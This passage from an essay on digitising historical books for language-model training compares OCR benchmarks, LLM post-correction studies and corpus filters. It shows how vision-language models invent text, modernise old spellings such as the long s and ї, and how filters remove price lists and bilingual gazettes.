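The 97.6% is a "reading" score, which treats the long s (ſ) as an ordinary s. FineBooks' *BHL OCR Leaderboard* also gives every model a stricter "diplomatic" score, which does not. A sample line from 1708, "clara intra Philoſophiæ Thalamos admiſsâ luce", has 45 characters, two of them long s's. A model that types those two as modern s's and gets everything else right has a CER of 0% on the reading score and 4.4% on the diplomatic score.

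Majstorovic and van Strien report that the models often modernise the long s and joined letters without marking the change. They conclude that current models are good enough to improve large training corpora but not to produce scholarly transcriptions. That seems right for training a general model, because replacing a long s with a modern one doesn't change the word, whereas misreading it as an f can turn "same" into "fame".

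The benchmark leaves out newspapers, handwriting, non-Latin scripts and Fraktur, the blackletter type of most older German books. It covers only six volumes, so the margins of error are wide and small differences in rank mean little. *Churro* (2025) describes a wider test, with newspapers, handwriting and 46 language groups. The best model in that test, a small one trained on such pages, scored 82.3% on print and 70.1% on handwriting. The two tests may measure accuracy differently, but the gap is large enough that nobody should assume 97.6% accuracy for a newspaper archive. This matters because US newspapers alone make up about a tenth of Common Corpus.

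The models differed most on nearly empty pages, where some invented text. A scanned book has many such pages, including flyleaves, covers and the backs of plates. If a page contains only a 20-character library stamp and a model writes a 1,000-character paragraph, the paragraph may read well, and a quality filter will probably keep it.

Other models repeat a phrase over and over. *What new OCR tools can offer BHL* reports that some models get stuck in such loops when compressed to run on a desktop computer, and never finish the page. A loop is much less worrying than an invented paragraph, because a simple program can find it and send the page to another model.

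### Modern spelling and medieval letters

Levine and colleagues found vision-language OCR inserting modern facts into old texts, but they don't report how often. *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs* (Levchenko, 2025) measured a milder form of the problem on 1,030 pages from 428 Russian books printed between 1750 and 1800. The pages came from a limited-access collection and had never been transcribed, so the 11 models tested could not have memorised transcriptions of them. Memorisation is harder to rule out for FineBooks, because its transcriptions are older than the models.

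Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a character error rate of 3.36%. Levchenko's three baseline OCR systems, including Tesseract, had rates between 21.55% and 45.96% on a sample of 100 pages. The new models were far better overall, but Gemini got 9.83% of the period's special letters wrong, nearly three times its general error rate.

Russia dropped several letters in a 1918 spelling reform, and publishers have since reprinted most older literature in the new spelling, so models have been trained on very little text in the old one. The models mostly kept the most common old letters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 91.7% of the instances of yat (ѣ), which the reform replaced with е. They did much worse with ї, which printers gradually gave up during the 18th century. No model kept more than 30.3% of the instances of ї, and two kept only 2.1%. In most cases the models wrote the later form, і.

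Some models also made the opposite mistake and inserted letters that Peter the Great had removed from ordinary print around 1708. Gemini 2.5 Flash added about one per document, while the Claude models added almost none. The average fell from 0.23 to 0.13 per document with a Russian prompt that described the period's type, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

Levchenko concludes that the models treat everything before the present as one "old" language, and that they cannot learn to tell periods apart without dates in their training data. The first claim fits the results, but the second goes too far, because a smaller OCR model trained on 575 hand-corrected pages had a CER of only 1.83%. The true rate may be slightly higher, since annotators made the reference text by correcting this model's own output, and any mistake they overlooked counts as a correct reading. Still,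 a few hundred corrected pages seem to solve most of the problem for one kind of printing type. The general models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Modernised spelling doesn't look like a mistake on the page. It hardly matters for a general model, but a historical language model trained on such pages would learn that 18th-century printers gave up ї decades earlier than they did. A linguist who used the text to date the change would get the same wrong answer.

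### Correcting text without the page

Many developers have no images and must correct the text without them. Earlier studies of text-only correction reached opposite conclusions. Boros and colleagues (2024) found that language models, including GPT-4, often made historical text worse, while Bourne (2024) reported that they could remove more than 60% of the character errors.

In *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on two collections for which people had made correct versions: ECCO, the 18th-century British collection, and a set of Finnish newspapers and journals from 1836 to 1918. The average character error rate (CER) was 7% for the English pages and 9% for the Finnish ones. The researchers asked the models to correct 200 test passages in each language, each about 300 tokens long.

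OpenAI's GPT-4o reduced the English error rate by 58.1%, and the best open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reduced it by 38.7%. One open model, Mixtral, made the English text worse. In Finnish, GPT-4o improved the text by 11.9%, but all six open models made it worse, by between 19% and 77%. None of the open models officially supports Finnish.

The Llama models tend to add remarks such as "Here is the corrected text:" and a list of the changes, so the researchers removed everything that did not line up with the original passage when scoring the output. Without this step, Llama's 38.7% improvement would have been a 53.6% deterioration.

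They also ignored differences between old and modern spelling, such as the long s in English and the use of w for v in Finnish. If they had counted modernised spellings as errors, GPT-4o's measured improvement for the same output would have fallen from 58.1% to 34.9% in English and become a loss of 10.1% in Finnish.

The model also has to correct a long book in pieces. Llama reduced the error rate by 29.1% in the ten words before a cut but by only 9.8% in the ten words after it, where it didn't have the preceding text. Supplying the previous passage raised the reduction after the cut to about 21%. Smaller models did not benefit, because the longer instructions sometimes led them to leave out part of the text.

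### One trial against correction, one in favour

Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026) tested correction in *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* because a question-answering system that works from scanned histories gave the name of the Visigothic king Liuva II as "Liuva 11". They compared 13 ways of extracting text from 14 publications about the Visigothic kingdom, mostly in Spanish, ranging from marked and stained scans to files that had never been on paper. They transcribed about 15 pages of each publication by hand. Five of the methods included correction by an eight-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. This table gives accuracy, which is 100% minus the CER.

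| Source of the text | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Marker (a parser that reads page images) | 98.70% | 82.82% |
| Docling with Tesseract | 89.06% | 78.77% |
| Docling with EasyOCR | 85.39% | 74.58% |
| PyMuPDF (copies text stored in the file) | 84.05% | 55.95% |
| Docling without OCR (also copies stored text) | 83.42% | 77.08% |

Correction lowered accuracy every time, although the prompt included instructions not to invent or rewrite anything. The model changed the Latin "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores", a valid word that the author had not written. It also failed to correct "vándulos" to "vándalos" (Vandals).

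The model sometimes returned explanations instead of corrected text, and this probably caused some of the loss, since Gómez Rey and colleagues describe no step for removing them. In the study by Kanerva and colleagues, removing such explanations was enough to turn a large loss into a large gain. On clean scans, Marker's accuracy fell from 99.56% to 51.66%, which is far too much for a few Latin words to explain. That category contained only three documents, so one excessively long answer could account for much of the drop. Gómez Rey and colleagues also tested only one correcting model, and it was fairly small. Their result is a good reason not to run a small model over text that is already 98.7% correct, but it doesn't settle whether correction works in general.

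A competition held the same year came out strongly in favour of correction. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, gave four teams the OCR text of newspapers and books in English, French and German, without the images. The test sets contained 740 passages. The error measure was

match error rate = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)

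H is the number of characters that match the correct text, and the other letters have the same meaning as in the CER. Because the denominator also includes insertions, the rate can't exceed 100%. The organisers also calculated a consistency score, which is the share of passages a system improved minus the share it made worse.

| System | Match error rate | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| National Library of France and Mistral AI | 0.50% | 0.90 |
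| British Library | 1.06% | 0.70 |
| University of La Rochelle | 1.76% | 0.36 |
| OCR text left alone | 2.26% | 0 |

The winning system removed 78% of the errors. To build it, the team further trained a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters on about 80 billion tokens of the library's pre-1900 documents, and then on some 10,000 correction examples. An automatic check flagged 42% of the first corrections as suspicious, for instance because text was missing or seemed to be invented. After up to three more attempts, the share fell to 6%.

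The fourth team, from the ENSIAS school in Morocco, did not enter every test and is missing from the table. It used the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 with only a prompt, as Gómez Rey and colleagues had. In English it reduced the error rate from 2.15% to 1.76%. In French the rate rose from 1.76% to 1.85%, although the consistency score was 0.595, meaning the system improved far more passages than it made worse. This is possible only if the passages it made worse were longer, or if the damage to them was greater than the gains elsewhere. A librarian who checked a handful of the French corrections would mostly have seen improvements and might well have approved the system.

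The competition's organisers had readers' searches in mind, so their scoring ignored capitals and punctuation, and their reference texts had no long s. A system could therefore modernise the long s without penalty. The organisers also discarded passages with a CER above 15%. Kanerva and colleagues likewise dropped about a tenth of their English pages, including those with large gaps, because a model that works only from the OCR text cannot restore what is missing from it. Neither trial shows what happens to passages like the nine out of twenty that Kocur could not correct by hand.

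### Why good text suffers most

A little arithmetic explains much of the disagreement. Let e be the share of characters that are wrong before correction, r the share of these that the model repairs, and f the share of correct characters that it spoils. Afterwards the error rate is

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)f

so correction helps only if e·r is greater than (1 − e)·f. Suppose a model repairs 70% of the errors and spoils 1% of the correct characters. On a page with a CER of 7%, like the average English page in Kanerva's study, the rate falls to about 3%. On a page with a CER of 0.4%, it rises to about 1.1%, almost three times what it was.

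In the competition, correction also reduced errors more when the OCR was worse. The organisers took pages from old German books and deliberately blurred some of the images before running the OCR. On the worst version, the best system reduced the error rate from 5.46% to 0.82%. On the untouched version, the best result was a reduction from 0.40% to 0.29%.

It would make sense, then, to correct only the bad pages. But correction also changes the kind of errors in the text, which the total doesn't show. In the example with the 7% page, the model introduced nearly a third of the remaining errors. The old errors were mostly strings like "houfe" or "Liuva 11", which a reader or a filter has some chance of catching, while the new ones are mostly real words in grammatical sentences, like "poseedores". A developer who measures quality with a spellchecker or a language detector will therefore overestimate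 the improvement.

### Guessing at what the page contained

Pleias acknowledges in *Post-OCR-Correction* that most of the cultural texts in the first release of Common Corpus had many errors, often at least one in every ten words, and that this was one of the main criticisms of the corpus. It responded with a dataset of one billion words corrected by a language model.

OCRonos, the corrector for Common Corpus, can rewrite badly damaged passages instead of restoring them, and the reason applies to any corrector that works without the image. Let o be the OCR text and t a possible original. Then

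P(t|o) is proportional to P(o|t) · P(t)

P(o|t) is the probability that the OCR would turn t into o, and P(t) is the probability that somebody would write t. A language model doesn't calculate the two separately, but a good corrector has to balance them somehow.

Kanerva and colleagues quote a passage from ECCO, with a CER of 19%, in which a man "went from Cbaud to Cbhh every Suday". The letters in "Suday" leave only one sensible candidate, "Sunday". The letters in "Cbaud" leave several, and P(t) largely decides between them. A model might well choose "Church", since people go to church on Sundays, and it might be right. But the corrected sentence would not show that "Sunday" is near certain and "Church" is a guess.

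When two columns run together or half a line is missing, the OCR text fits a huge number of possible originals about equally well, so the model writes what such a passage usually contains. This produces readable prose but is a poor way to recover a particular page, because unusual names, odd prices and eccentric opinions have a low prior probability P(t) and are lost first.

Correction can also make OCR errors more harmful in training. Suppose the OCR has garbled a rare surname in 200 different ways. A model would average these errors out in pretraining, but if a corrector changes most of them to the nearest common surname, the scattered errors become a systematic one that the model could learn. Nobody seems to have tested this, although it would only take training two small models, one on the raw text and one on the corrected text.

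### What filters take with them

Filtering adds no words, so it can't invent anything. It can still distort a corpus by what it removes. Kocur documents this unusually well for the Polish corpus Wieszcz-XIX. Before looking at individual lines, the filter applied four tests to every document from the Internet Archive:

- At least 60% of the text had to be alphabetic. Prose usually has 75% to 80%, and tables and failed scans about 30%.
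- At least 3% of the words had to be very common Polish ones.
- The text needed a minimum share of Polish accented letters, which excluded other languages in the Latin alphabet.
- Less than 0.5% of the text could be Cyrillic.

The thresholds greatly affect which texts are kept. If Kocur had required 5% common words instead of 3%, the filter would have removed 373 files, including Orgelbrand's encyclopedia, which he considers the densest available source on what educated 19th-century Poles knew. Encyclopedia entries use few words like "and" and "which", so they score lower on this measure than a gossip column does. The Cyrillic rule removed bilingual gazettes from the Russian period. Kocur describes these as the dirtiest documents in the collection, but they were also where the two languages appeared side by side.

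The line filter then removed 9.9% of the lines and, with them, 52% of all digits, so the average dropped line had about ten times as many digits as the average line that survived. The filter requires 55% of a line's words to be alphabetic. It would drop the price-list line "Wheat 4 50 4 75 5 00", where only one of seven words is, even if the OCR read every figure correctly. It would keep two interleaved columns of prose, although the text would be scrambled. Lines with dates are affected in the same way as price lists, and a model trained on the remaining text is exposed to much less of a period's prices, statistics and dates than readers at the time were.

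Quality thresholds can disadvantage some languages just as much. Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard volumes with two OCR scores above 92, which suited an English model. In a multilingual corpus, the same rule would remove a larger share of the text in scripts that OCR reads badly, such as Khmer or Sinhala. One of the two scores depends on recognising a text's language, so even a perfectly transcribed book could fail if the detector doesn't cover its language.

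Kocur found that no document in the scanned collection was mostly noise, so removing whole documents would have discarded a lot of good text. He published the rate of suspicious words for each document and let users choose their own limit. Lowering the limit from 5% to 3% would raise the share of scanned text removed from 2.1% to 13.3%. Letting users choose seems better than fixing one limit, since a historian of prices and a developer who wants clean prose need different ones.

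Narrow rules, like those that helped talkie and those that removed running heads from Institutional Books, are safer than general quality tests. The page-number rule damaged the *Ready Reckoner*, but because a rule does the same thing every time, it was easy to work out which lines had gone and why once somebody noticed the damage. One of Gómez Rey and colleagues' objections to language models is that their output can vary from one run to the next.

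### Training on the text as it is

Developers could also leave the text alone and change the training. In May 2026, for example, Guo and colleagues proposed a warm-up on artificial sequences. This method deletes nothing, so price lists and bilingual gazettes stay in the corpus.

Guo and colleagues tested noise-tolerant training on noise that differs from ordinary text in ways a model can detect, but fluent errors look like ordinary text. If every copy of a book has the wrong date or a modernised word, a model can't tell that the token isn't the author's, however tolerant of noise it is. The same holds for "weft" in place of "west" when nearby text gives no other sign of a bad scan. Noise-tolerant training might reduce the need to filter, but it can't make up for a corrector that has replaced garbled words with plausible but wrong ones.

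### Keeping both versions

Fluent errors are hard to find unless there is another version of the text to compare. Cargnelutti and colleagues released the original OCR text of Institutional Books alongside the post-processed text, and labelled generated metadata with the suffix "_gen".

If a collection is published with the original and corrected texts in separate columns, a later user can compare them word by word and list every change, such as "possessores" to "poseedores". Sorting the changes by frequency would bring the systematic ones to the top, so a few hours of reading might catch a mistake that the corrector had made in thousands of books. The user could then undo that change and keep the rest. When a better corrector appears, the user can also run it on the original text instead of the old corrector's output.

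With labels on the metadata, someone building a historical language model could use generated dates only for books that somebody has checked.

Wieszcz-XIX preserves only part of the record of its filtering. Kocur logged every rejected document with the filter settings that caused the rejection, so if a test is loosened, the affected documents can be found and reconsidered. But the published corpus contains only the text left after the line filter, so a user who wants the price lists has to download the originals again and run Kocur's code with different settings.

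Keeping an original doesn't help with fluent errors that come from the OCR itself, because the first version of the text is already wrong. The nearest substitute is a second reading by a different kind of program, as in the Boston newspaper dataset. If a vision-language model adds a modern fact to a page from 1910, Tesseract's version will probably have nothing or a string of garbage in the same place. Both checks work only if the versions stay together. Pretraining needs only one version, so a developer who copies the cleaner column into a new dataset passes on the corrections without any means of checking them.
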